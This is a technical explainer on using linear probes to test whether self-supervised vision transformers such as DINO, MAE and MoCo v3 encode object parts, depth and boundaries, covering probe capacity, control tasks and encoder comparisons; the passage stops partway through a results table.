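# Linear probes for object parts and geometry in networks trained without labels

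## Networks trained without labels, and what counts as a part

Image-recognition networks traditionally learn from labels. People sort photographs into categories such as "sports car" or "goldfinch", and training adjusts the network's weights until its output matches those categories. Self-supervised training uses no labels. The network learns to solve a task made from the images themselves, such as matching two crops of one photograph or filling in hidden squares, and engineers then reuse its internal vectors for other purposes. Although this training never specifies what a wheel, a beak or a distance is, researchers can often recover this information from the vectors with a linear probe. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regressor that they train separately, on labelled examples, to predict one chosen property while the network stays frozen, with its weights unchanged. How much a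 successful probe proves depends on how the network stores an image and what it was trained to do.

### One image through a vision transformer

Most of the evidence comes from vision transformers. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, a design from language processing, to images with as few changes as they could.

The network cuts an image $H$ pixels high and $W$ pixels wide into $N = HW/P^2$ square patches with sides of $P$ pixels. With $P = 16$, a 224 × 224 photograph of a car gives 196 patches. Each patch has 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a linear map turns into a vector of fixed length $D$ (768 numbers in the "Base" size of the network, 1,024 in "Large"). This vector is the patch token, and the network updates it at every layer. A wheel 48 pixels across covers about nine patches, so no single token corresponds to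 the wheel.

The network adds a position embedding, a vector specific to one place in the sequence, to every patch token. These embeddings initially contain no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the network has to learn which patches are neighbours. The sequence also includes a class token alongside the 196 patch tokens. This extra vector corresponds to no patch and gathers information from the whole image.

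The 197 tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the Base size and 24 in Large. Each layer has two steps. In the attention step, linear maps produce three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. The network compares each token's query with the keys of all tokens, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and forms the weighted sum of the values:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

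Here the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the dimension of each query. Several such operations, called heads, run in parallel with different weights. In the second step, a small two-layer network processes each token separately. Each step adds its result to the input token, so information from early layers can remain in late ones.

Attention has no distance limit, so a patch token can contain information from outside its own position in the image. A patch on the rim of the wheel enters the network as 256 pixels of rim, but after one layer its token may also contain information from the headlight, the road or the other wheel.

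### The training tasks

Researchers usually use DeiT as the supervised network for comparison. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (*Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, 2020) trained it on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in a thousand classes. A linear classifier predicts the label from the final class token. The patch tokens have no target of their own, and the label affects them only through attention.

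MoCo v3 learns by contrastive matching. Chen, Xie and He (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, take two random crops of each photograph, distort them, and pass them through two encoders, the second of which is a slowly moving average of the first. Call the first output $q$. Training pulls it towards $k^+$, the other encoder's output for the same photograph, and away from the outputs $k^-$ for other photographs in the batch:

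$$\text{loss}(q) = \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{k^-} e^{(q\cdot k^- \,-\, q\cdot k^+)/\tau}\Bigr)$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates near matches from far ones. As in DeiT, the output comes from the class token.

*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduces DINO, which learns without comparing different photographs. It uses self-distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the output of a teacher network whose weights are a moving average of the student's past weights. The teacher receives only large crops, which typically cover more than half of the image, while the student receives both large and small crops. The student therefore has to match what the teacher computes from most of a car, using a crop that might show little more than a wheel and some road. Each network turns its class token into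 a probability distribution over many output slots, which have no assigned meaning, and the loss is the cross-entropy $-\sum_i p_t^{(i)} \log p_s^{(i)}$ between teacher and student. Two adjustments to the teacher's output keep the networks from producing the same output for every image.

The masked autoencoder (MAE) learns by predicting pixels. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) remove a random 75% of an image's patches and give the encoder only the remaining 49 of 196. A small decoder then predicts the colour values of the missing patches, and the loss is the mean squared error on those patches alone. After training, users keep only the encoder.

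*iBOT* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2021) combines the two ideas. It keeps DINO's loss on the class token and adds a second loss on patch tokens. The student receives an image with some patches masked, the teacher receives the full image, and the student must match the teacher's output at each masked position. The target is a learned description of the patch rather than its pixels. The method needs both losses. When Zhou and colleagues removed the class-token loss, the accuracy of a linear classifier on ImageNet fell from 74.2% to 29.8%.

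DINOv2 and DINOv3 are scaled-up versions of this hybrid. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) combined the DINO and iBOT losses with a term that spreads the vectors of a batch apart, and trained a network of 1.1 billion weights on 142 million images. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) scaled up to about 7 billion weights and met a problem that matters for probing patches. Image classification kept improving during training, but segmentation from the patch tokens got worse after about 200,000 steps. Over the same period, the patch tokens grew more similar to the class token. Their remedy, Gram anchoring, keeps the similarities between all pairs of patches in an image close to those produced by an earlier copy of the network, while leaving the individual vectors free to change.

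Oquab and colleagues used no labels, captions or other metadata, but they picked their web images by similarity to existing curated collections, including ImageNet-22k and several fine-grained datasets, which separate closely related categories. Siméoni and colleagues drew a tenth of their training batches from ImageNet alone. Neither loss uses labels, but human decisions about which categories to build datasets for influenced which images the networks were trained on.

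### Parts, geometry and features without names

Here, a part is a region of an object that recurs across images of that kind of object, such as the wheel of a car or the beak of a bird. Some papers use the word more loosely. *Understanding Self-Supervised Pretraining with Part-Aware Representation Learning* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2023) uses it for whatever portion of an object falls inside a random crop or a set of visible patches, which may be half a door and a slice of tyre. These fragments are the input to the training task, whereas annotators outline, and probes predict, parts in the stricter sense. An argument that training on fragments favours parts therefore has to explain why it would favour parts in the stricter sense.

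Geometric properties describe the scene's shape and apply to any surface, whether or not it has a name. Depth is the distance from the camera to the surface visible at a given pixel. A surface normal is the direction at right angles to that surface, written as three numbers. It points upwards on the road under the car and sideways on the car's door. A boundary is a line in the image where one object or surface stops and another begins. Depth and normals are continuous, so a probe for them is a regressor, while a probe for boundaries classifies each location as boundary or not.

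None of the losses above has a term for parts, depth or boundaries. MAE's targets are colour values, and the targets of DINO and iBOT are distributions over slots without assigned meanings. A wheel, a depth or a boundary is therefore an unnamed feature, meaning a regularity in the network's vectors that is not specified by the training loss or any training label. Training can still reward unnamed features, since a network may well fill in a hidden patch better if its vectors encode that the patch belongs to a wheel. Supervised networks can have unnamed features too. DeiT's label for an image of a car identifies the car but not the wheel or its distance. Comparing DINO with DeiT therefore tests the effect of object labels, since neither network has part labels.

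Networks trained without labels learn regularities that look like object parts and boundaries. Caron and colleagues found object outlines in the attention of DINO's class token in the last layer. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), a review of the method, reports that masks made by thresholding this attention reach a Jaccard similarity (overlap divided by union) of 45.9% with the true regions, against 27.3% for a supervised vision transformer. Oquab and colleagues computed the main directions of variation among the patch tokens of related images and coloured the patches accordingly. The same parts took the same colours despite changes of pose and style. Zhou and colleagues collected the 36 patches with the highest confidence for individual output slots of iBOT. Some collections were all headlights or all dogs' ears. Others were striped or curly surfaces, which recur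 just as reliably but few people would call parts.

*RATS! Patches Talk Through Registers* (2026), which proposes a new architecture for finding parts, states the general view that part-level structure is already latent in self-supervised features, although vision transformers have no explicit mechanism for grouping patches. If the network represents a wheel at all, it does so through something that the tokens of about nine patches have in common.

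People chose the names "headlight" and "dog's ear" after looking at the collections. With probes, the naming has to come earlier. To train a probe for wheels, someone must first outline wheels in a set of photographs, so a probe can test only for features that someone has already named. If the network's vectors distinguish some other recurring region, such as the dark gap between tyre and bodywork, no probe will reveal it until an annotator outlines it. This also makes scores hard to interpret. A poor score for "wheel" may mean that the network divides the car into different parts. Even a good score does not establish that the network uses the annotators' division, because a probe can pick out the wheel from vectors that are organised around something else. Methods that group the vectors first and name the groups afterwards avoid some of this problem, though a person still supplies the names.

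### Four claims about a wheel

Suppose a linear probe on the patch tokens of a frozen DINOv2 correctly picks out wheel patches in photographs it was not trained on. Someone who concludes from this that the network "knows about wheels" is making four separate claims: that the information is present, that it is linearly readable, that it concerns the wheel and not the whole car, and that the network uses it.

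Information is present in a set of vectors if some function of them, however complicated, could recover it, which is a weak requirement. Chen and colleagues note that the map from a 16 × 16 patch to a vector of 768 numbers should preserve the patch's information even when its weights are random. When they fixed that map at random values and trained the rest of MoCo v3, accuracy on ImageNet rose, in one setting by 1.7 points to 73.4%. The tokens that enter an untrained network together already contain the information about every wheel in the picture, so the presence of that information is not evidence of learning.

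A wheel is linearly readable if a weighted sum of the token's numbers is enough to tell wheel from non-wheel. This is a stronger claim than saying the token contains that information, which might take nonlinear computation to extract. The clearest measurement of the gap between the two comes from depth estimation. *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (2026) compares three readouts on the same frozen networks, all of the Large size. The readouts are a linear probe, a small nonlinear network (an MLP) that also works on a single token at a time, and a DPT decoder, which is much larger and combines several layers and the whole image. The score is the share of pixels where the predicted depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the true value, a standard measure for depth.

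| Frozen network | Linear probe | MLP on one token | DPT decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.916 | 0.933 | 0.948 |
| iBOT | 0.820 | 0.838 | 0.852 |
| MAE | 0.603 | 0.639 | 0.702 |

The large DPT decoder scores only about 0.03 higher than a weighted sum on DINOv2, but about 0.10 higher on MAE, so a linear probe misses more of what can be recovered from MAE. MAE with its best readout still scores far below DINOv2 with its worst, so the main reason for MAE's low score on these readouts cannot be that its information is hard to read linearly. The paper treats the DPT result as the upper bound on the geometry in the vectors, which seems too strong. A better decoder might recover more, and a decoder this large may be inferring some of the depth itself from cues spread across the image.

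It is hard to establish that the information concerns the wheel, because attention mixes the tokens. A probe could score well on wheel patches by detecting "car" together with "near the bottom of the object", neither of which is a fact about the wheel. Siméoni and colleagues observed that patch tokens drift towards the class token, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously. An experiment by Zhu and colleagues gives another reason. They searched ImageNet for the image patches most similar to a given one. When they used vectors from MoCo v3's encoder, they found mostly the same part, such as other dogs' mouths. When they used vectors from the projection head, the small network that sits on top of the encoder during training, they tended to find other parts of the same kind of object as well. Whether a vector describes a part or a whole can therefore change within a few layers of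 one network.

Saying that a network uses wheel information is a causal claim. A linear probe can't establish it, because the researcher fits the probe's weights after training and the network may never compute the same weighted sum. Showing use requires removing or scrambling the wheel information (an ablation) and checking whether performance on a specific task gets worse. The choice of task matters because a self-supervised network has no single task once its training heads are removed. Wheel information might matter for filling in hidden patches but not for telling a car from a van. A network could also use wheel information in a form that a linear probe misses, because its later layers are nonlinear.

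## How a linear probe works and which controls its score needs

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of an image network. They called these classifiers "probes" and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in the network.

Alain and Bengio found that linear probes did better on deeper layers, even though a deeper layer cannot contain more information about the image than the earlier layers it is computed from. In ResNet-50, an older type of image network trained with labels, the probe's error on ImageNet's thousand classes fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. They argued that the network rearranges information into a form that a simple classifier can use, and that a linear probe measures how far this has gone. The size of the fall is hard to interpret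 because the probed vectors also grew from 256 numbers to 2,048, which gave the later probes more weights to fit. A vision transformer avoids this problem because its tokens have the same length at every layer.

### Fitting the probe

To probe for wheels, a researcher splits the annotated photographs into training, validation and test sets. All patches from one photograph have to stay in the same set, because they share the car's colour and lighting, and a probe trained on some of them could recognise the others from those cues alone. The researcher then runs every photograph through the frozen network and stores the patch tokens from a chosen layer $l$.

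Let $h_i$ be one of these tokens, a vector of $D$ numbers. For $K$ classes, the probe computes

$$p_i = \text{softmax}(W h_i + b)$$

Here $W$ is a table of $K \times D$ weights, $b$ contains one constant (the bias) per class, and the softmax turns the $K$ scores into probabilities that sum to one. If $y_i$ is the correct class of patch $i$, training looks for the $W$ and $b$ that minimise the cross-entropy over $n$ training patches:

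$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i[y_i]$$

For a continuous property such as depth, the probe outputs a number instead of probabilities, and training minimises the squared error against the true value $z_i$:

$$\hat z_i = w \cdot h_i + b, \qquad L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i - \hat z_i)^2$$

A probe for surface normals has three such outputs. Both losses are convex in the weights, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum worse than the best solution. Finally, the researcher applies the fitted weights to the test photographs and reports the score.

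To see what the weights do, suppose each token has only two numbers and the probe only has to separate wheels from everything else. The probe then needs only one weight vector, and the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns its score $s$ into a probability. With $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -1$, the probe gives the following results for three patches.

| Patch | Token | Score $2h_1 - h_2 - 1$ | Probability of "wheel" |
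|---|---|---|---|
| Rim | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Door | (1, 2) | −1 | 0.27 |
| Road | (0.5, 1.5) | −1.5 | 0.18 |

The score is zero along a straight line, and the probe classifies everything on one side of it as a wheel. Each training step adds a small multiple of $(y - p)\,h$ to $w$, where $y$ is 1 for a wheel and 0 otherwise. For the rim patch, $(y - p)\,h$ is 0.12 × (2, 1), which moves $w$ towards that patch's token. For the door patch it is −0.27 × (1, 2), which moves $w$ away from the door's token. If $w$ starts at zero, the trained wheel vector is a weighted sum of wheel tokens minus a weighted sum of other tokens, so it depends on the labelled photographs as well as on the network. For example, if all the training cars stand on asphalt, the vector may include some features of asphalt.

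Papers often describe this probe as a 1×1 convolution. A convolution moves a window across the patch grid and computes the same weighted sum at every stop. A 3×3 window would combine nine tokens, but a 1×1 window contains only one, so the output for class $k$ at row $r$ and column $c$ is

$$s_{rck} = \sum_{d=1}^{D} W_{kd}\,h_{rcd} + b_k$$

which is the formula above applied to every patch with the same weights. Annotators outline pixels and not patches, so something has to bridge the two resolutions. *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026), a study of segmentation in language models that accept images, arranges the patch scores in a 24 × 24 grid, interpolates them to the size of the image and computes the loss against the full mask. The interpolation blends the scores of neighbouring patches, though each score still comes from one token.

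A probe for 193 part classes on tokens of 768 numbers has 193 × 768 weights and 193 biases, for a total of 148,417 parameters, or 769 per class. A linear rule with 769 parameters can fit any labeling of up to 769 tokens as "wheel" or "not wheel", unless the tokens are arranged in a special way. A perfect score on a small training set therefore doesn't show that the tokens encode the parts. Even on test photographs, a rare part may score poorly only because the probe had too few training examples of it.

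Linear probe scores from different papers may not be comparable, because the probes can receive different inputs. For depth, *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction* (2026) follows the DINOv2 protocol and gives the probe the patch token and the class token from four layers. In the Base size this would be 6,144 numbers per patch instead of 768. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) also appends the class token to every patch token for segmentation. These readouts are still linear, but they no longer test what a patch token contains. The class token adds the same amount to the wheel score of every patch in a photograph, so it can raise that score whenever the photograph shows a car.

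Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) show in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* that a probe's score also depends on which part of a layer it reads. They ran nearly 90,000 probes for image classification on 15 networks and 18 datasets, using the average of the patch vectors. In 64.8% of the 270 network-dataset pairs, the best score came from the hidden values of the small two-layer network inside a layer rather than the layer's output tokens. These hidden vectors generally have more entries, so the larger probe they require may account for part of the gain.

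Odonnat and colleagues chose these best locations by their test scores, so they treat the results as upper bounds. Other papers are less careful. *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports the best mIoU over all probe settings and evaluation steps, and *From Drop-off to Recovery* picks the best training checkpoint on the same validation set it uses to report results. The highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. This bias probably matters little when two networks differ by ten points and every network gets the same search, but it could produce a half-point difference.

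### The dispute over probe capacity

Scoring a probe on test photographs rules out the simplest kind of memorisation. It does not show whether the network had already organised its vectors by part or the probe learned to compute the parts from other information in the vectors. A probe with more capacity, meaning one that can fit more complicated functions, can do more of this computation.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can memorise by training it on random labels, which no network could have learned. Their real task was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe on the language model ELMo assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can succeed on this task only by identifying the word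 from its vector and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units (an MLP) reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The MLP's 0.1-point advantage on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that the vectors contain anything the linear probe missed. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised the MLP's selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Hewitt and Liang suggest treating a probe's score as a product of both what the probe can learn and what the vectors contain.

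Patches do not recur exactly as words do, so an image version of the control needs some substitute for the distinct word. One possibility is to sort patches by their pixels into 1,000 groups that look alike and give each group a random part label. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Probe | Real part labels | Random label per group | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 80% | 35% | 45 |
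| MLP | 82% | 76% | 6 |

The MLP gains two points on the real parts but 41 on arbitrary ones, so memorisation could easily explain the two points. The linear probe's 80% is much harder to explain by memorisation. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) makes a similar comparison over a range of probe sizes. It probes robot-control networks for how much of a task remains, widening an MLP step by step and comparing its gains on the true labels with its gains on shuffled ones.

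High selectivity does not show that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property", although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes it to mean this. A probe that reads only "car, low in the picture" would be selective too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), after its own probe reached 74.48% on a random-tag task, objects that random labels do not guarantee that the vectors lack the information needed to learn them. The vectors contain word identity, so control accuracy depends on how easily a probe can read it there as well as on how much the probe can memorise. In Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers, ELMo's second layer gave slightly lower accuracy than its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that the first layer was more accurate because word identity is easier to read there.

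Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, keep the probe as it is and change the score. They imagine a sender who has the vectors and the labels, and a receiver who has only the vectors. The score is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels. In the "online" version, the sender transmits a first block of $t_1$ labels without any help, at a cost of $\log_2 K$ bits each. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue through blocks that end at $t_2, \dots, t_S$:

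$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\bigl(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\bigr)$$

Here $\theta_i$ stands for the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ labels. Encoding wheel or non-wheel labels for 1,000 patches takes 1,000 bits without a probe. If a probe trained on 100 of them gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for each of the other 900, the total is 100 + 900 × 0.152, or about 237 bits. If the probe needs 500 patches to reach that probability, the total is about 576 bits, even though both probes end up equally accurate. Description length is therefore shorter for vectors from which a probe can learn the property quickly.

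In one of Voita and Titov's tests, on ELMo's lowest layer, a large MLP was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to transmit, compared with 173 for the real ones. Code length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. When they replaced all the weights above the lowest layer with random ones, part-of-speech accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. The method looks well suited to image probes, because part labels are expensive and the online version only requires training the usual probe on growing subsets of the data.

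Against all of this, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that a researcher should always use the strongest probe available. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information $I(T;R)$, the number of bits by which the vector $R$ reduces uncertainty about the label $T$. Nobody can compute this quantity directly, but every probe $q$ gives a lower bound:

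$$I(T;R) \;\geq\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label without the vector, and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's expected cross-entropy. A better probe has a lower cross-entropy and gives a tighter bound on the information, while a deliberately weak probe underestimates it. On this view, the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it" is a false dichotomy, and there is no reason to penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language.

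The argument is sound for the claim that information is present, but Pimentel and colleagues themselves point out an awkward result. As long as no two sentences produce the same vectors, the vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. Likewise, if every photograph gives a different set of tokens, a perfect probe could not be used to distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that research should turn to how easily a probe can extract the information, but they do not define ease. For a claim about linear readability, the restriction to a weighted sum is part of the claim, so a stronger probe would test something else.

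Belinkov (2021) reviewed the debate over probes in language processing and concluded in *Probing Classifiers* that they rarely support absolute claims about the quality of a representation. With good controls, they do support relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one network than from another. He advises researchers to report upper and lower bounds, as well as the probe's complexity when they are studying ease of extraction. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) still describes a field divided between those who favor minimal probes and those who favor the most expressive ones, while *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) treats accuracy and probe complexity as quantities to read together.

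### Controls for an image probe

Even a probe with limited capacity can score well because of regularities in photographs that have nothing to do with what the network learned. Each of the following controls tests one such explanation for a good score.

| Control | Procedure | Explanation it can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Majority class | Always predict the commonest label, or the average depth | The score comes from unequal class sizes |
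| Random weights | Fit the same probe on an untrained copy of the network | The architecture and the dataset give the score for free |
| Patch position | Predict the label from the patch's row and column alone | The score comes from the usual layout of photographs |
| Raw pixels | Fit the same probe on the patch's colour values | Local colour and simple texture are enough |
| Separate test domain | Apply the fitted probe to another kind of image | The score comes from quirks of the training photographs |

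If 5% of patches show a wheel, a probe that always answers "not wheel" is 95% accurate. Its mIoU is 47.5%, the average of 95% for the background and zero for the wheel. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on wheel patches and on other patches, is 50%. *Which Direction to Choose?* (2025) uses balanced scores for this reason. Plain accuracy might have hidden the failure it found in MAE. With a linear rule, most MAE tokens scored about 0.5, the level of a random classifier, while DINO's did well.

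The random-weight control is necessary because linear probes can score well even on untrained networks. On images of handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that passing the pixels through untrained layers reduced a linear probe's error from 8% to 2%. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy from an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, against 97.2% from ELMo's first layer. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) explain in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a random nonlinear network with enough outputs computes so many functions of its input that some weighted sum of them comes close to almost any smooth property. In their simulation of a scene with two underlying coordinates, a linear probe recovered both almost perfectly from a random network only about 100 units wide.

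Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also measure the opposite direction, the share of the vectors' variance that a linear function of the true properties can predict. In the simulation, this share was about 0.2 for the random network and 0.99 for one trained to output the coordinates under a strong penalty on large weights. Without the penalty it was 0.78, although the ordinary probe's score was still perfect. Six pretrained vision transformers, tested on artificial scenes, fell between a random network and one dominated by the scene's properties. A low share would be weaker evidence against a wheel probe, because wheels explain little of the variation between patches in ordinary photographs. For such cases, the paper gives an upper limit on the share a single property can explain, which is the share of variance along the direction in which the vectors vary most.

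A fully random network differs from a trained one in many ways at once, including the overall size of its weights. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* adds controls that preserve one property of the trained weights and randomise the rest. A good score on such a control would suggest that the preserved property is enough to produce it and that the detailed weights matter less.

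The simplest control for position predicts parts without the network, using only how often each part appears in each of the 196 grid cells in the training masks. Road is usually at the bottom of a photograph and sky at the top, so this may do well for depth and passably for wheels. A stricter control shuffles the real labels among patches that share a grid cell, which preserves these frequencies but removes any other link between patches and labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does the same with text positions in two language models. Its score is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on shuffled labels by 0.284 and 0.263 on average, so position did not account for the whole result. *Refit the Probe* (2026) instead shuffles whole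 label sequences between texts. The equivalent for images would be to give each photograph the part mask of another, which also preserves the shapes of the parts.

In the Base size, a patch has as many colour values as its token has numbers, so the pixel probe and the token probe have the same number of parameters. But attention also brings information from the rest of the image into the token, so the token probe may score higher because of this context and not because of anything the network learned about wheels. An untrained copy of the network also mixes context into its tokens, which is one reason to run both controls. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for benchmark questions that leaked into a language model's training data, goes further and compares its probe with the strongest classifier it can build from surface differences between the two sets of questions. Doing the same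 for images would require a definition of "surface", such as colour and texture statistics, because a strong enough classifier on pixels would itself detect wheels.

Testing on a separate domain means fitting the probe on, for example, daytime photographs and applying it unchanged to drawings or night scenes. Odonnat and colleagues trained classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on copies with blur, noise, snow or altered contrast. As the damage increased, the best layer moved earlier in the network, so the ranking of layers can depend on the test domain. If the probe fails on the new domain, the wheel direction may have changed, or it may have stayed the same while all the tokens shifted and left the probe's threshold in the wrong place. Success isn't conclusive either, because in the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues the random network also transferred well once it was wide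 enough.

A probe that passes all five controls can still be reading "car, lower half" and not "wheel".

### Nonlinear probes and what a low score means

With 1,000 hidden units and 193 part classes, an MLP probe has 962,193 parameters, about six and a half times as many as the linear probe. It can also separate classes that a linear probe cannot. Suppose each token is two numbers, $(h_1, h_2)$, with wheels at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and other patches at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The token fully determines whether a patch is a wheel, but no straight line separates the two sets, so every linear probe makes mistakes. An MLP probe can separate them with two hidden units. One outputs $h_1 + h_2$ when that sum is positive and zero otherwise, and the other does the same for $-h_1 - h_2$. Their outputs add up to 2 for every wheel and 0 for every other patch.

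An attentive probe addresses another limitation, which arises when the property belongs to the whole image, such as whether a photograph contains a wheel. The usual linear probe for such questions takes either the class token or the average of all patch tokens. In an average over 196 patches, a wheel that covers nine of them contributes less than 5%. The attentive probe learns which patches to weight. In its simplest form it has one learned query vector $q$ and computes

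$$a_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_i}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot h_j}}, \qquad c = \sum_i a_i h_i$$

before a linear classifier reads $c$. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) computes the weights with a small MLP instead. According to *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025), the choice of readout matters most for networks like MAE, whose training leaves information spread over the patches, while DINO's training gathers it into a global description. A comparison of the two that uses only the class token or the average therefore favours DINO. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) avoids relying on a single readout by reporting linear probes on the average and on the class token alongside attentive ones.

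An attentive probe may fail because its attention misses the right patches. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) tests for this with an "oracle" readout, which averages only the tokens inside a region that annotators marked. If the oracle succeeds where the learned attention fails, the tokens contained the information but the probe did not locate it reliably.

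Larger decoders, such as the DPT decoder in the depth comparison above, can recover information that earlier layers stored and later layers discarded, and can smooth out errors in single patches. A high score from such a decoder is weak evidence about any single token, because the decoder may have computed part of the answer itself. Probes on pairs of patches, as in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025), test a relation between two tokens rather than the content of one.

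A linear probe can therefore score low even when the information is present, because it may be stored nonlinearly, spread over several tokens or easier to read at another layer. The probe may also have had too few labels, and using a more powerful probe does not remove that problem. In one of the language-style tasks in *Refit the Probe*, an MLP scored 0.525 and the linear probe scored 0.560, even though an MLP can represent any linear rule. Pimentel and colleagues had the same problem with BERT, a language model whose vectors depend on the whole sentence. In theory, these vectors contain at least as much information about part of speech as a fixed vector for each word, but in six of eleven languages their best probes extracted less from BERT's vectors than from the fixed ones. They attribute this to limited training data.

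## Which training methods make object parts readable

Zhu and colleagues compared seven frozen networks on object parts and whole objects, mainly with linear probes. They first argued that training without labels should favour parts.

### Why crops and masks might favour parts

A random crop of a photograph usually contains only part of an object. Suppose one crop of a car shows the front wheel and another shows the rear window. MoCo v3 and DINO train a network to give matching outputs for the two, although an accurate description of a wheel differs from an accurate description of a window. Zhu and colleagues argue that the projection head, the small network on top of the encoder during training, resolves this conflict. If $f$ is the encoder, $g$ the projection head and $V_i$ the $i$-th crop, the loss has the form

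$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \ell\bigl(g(f(V_i)),\; g(f(V_j))\bigr)$$

where $\ell$ is a penalty for disagreement. Only the outputs of $g$ have to agree. The encoder can therefore describe a wheel, and the head can turn "wheel" into "car". Zhu and colleagues call this a part-to-whole task. Engineers discard the head after training, so on this account they throw away the stage that describes whole objects and keep the one that describes parts.

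The paper describes filling in hidden patches as a part-to-part task. If the mask covers a car's wheel, the network has to predict it from the door and the bonnet, and it should do better if its vectors specify which parts are visible. MAE predicts pixels, while BEiT and CAE (context autoencoder), two other masked methods in the comparison, predict a code for each hidden patch, taken from a fixed vocabulary that another network learned earlier. CAE also has a separate module that uses the encoder's vectors for the visible patches to predict its vectors for the hidden ones.

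Neither task strictly requires a network to represent object parts such as wheels and beaks. A projection head could map "shiny red metal" to "car" without information about wheels, and a network can often fill in a hidden patch by continuing the texture next to it.

The contrast with supervised training is also confounded, because DeiT learns a part-to-whole task too. Like MoCo v3, it trains on random crops covering between 8% and 100% of the photograph, and it has to output "sports car" for a crop that may show only a wheel. But DeiT has only a linear classifier on top, so its encoder has to do most of the conversion from wheel to car. If the argument is right, the discarded head may matter as much as the absence of labels. Training DeiT with a larger head and then discarding that head would help separate the two effects, but the comparison includes no such network.

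### Seven encoders, tested on parts and objects

Zhu and colleagues used publicly available Base-size encoders and kept them frozen. Each encoder was trained with its own recipe, and training length ranged from 300 passes over the data for DeiT to 1,600 for MAE and CAE.

For the retrieval test, the researchers cut square patches around labelled points on birds (right eye, right leg, left wing and tail) and people (nose, right wrist and left ankle). They enlarged each patch to 224 × 224 pixels, ran it through the network as if it were a whole photograph, and ranked all the other patches by their similarity to it. The score is average precision, which reaches 100 when every patch of the same part ranks above every patch of a different one. The test uses no trained probe. They repeated it with crops of whole objects. In the table, "before" and "after" mean vectors taken before and after the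 projection head, which only three of the networks have.

| Encoder | Bird parts, before | Bird parts, after | Human parts, before | Human parts, after | Whole objects, before | Whole objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT (labels) | 35.0 | – | 44.1 | – | 71.2 | – |
| MoCo v3 | 50.8 | 28.4 | 52.3 | 36.8 | 47.7 | 55.9 |
| DINO | 48.9 | 31.7 | 51.8 | 41.2 | 38.0 | 57.3 |
| BEiT | 27.9 | – | 35.3 | – | 11.7 | – |
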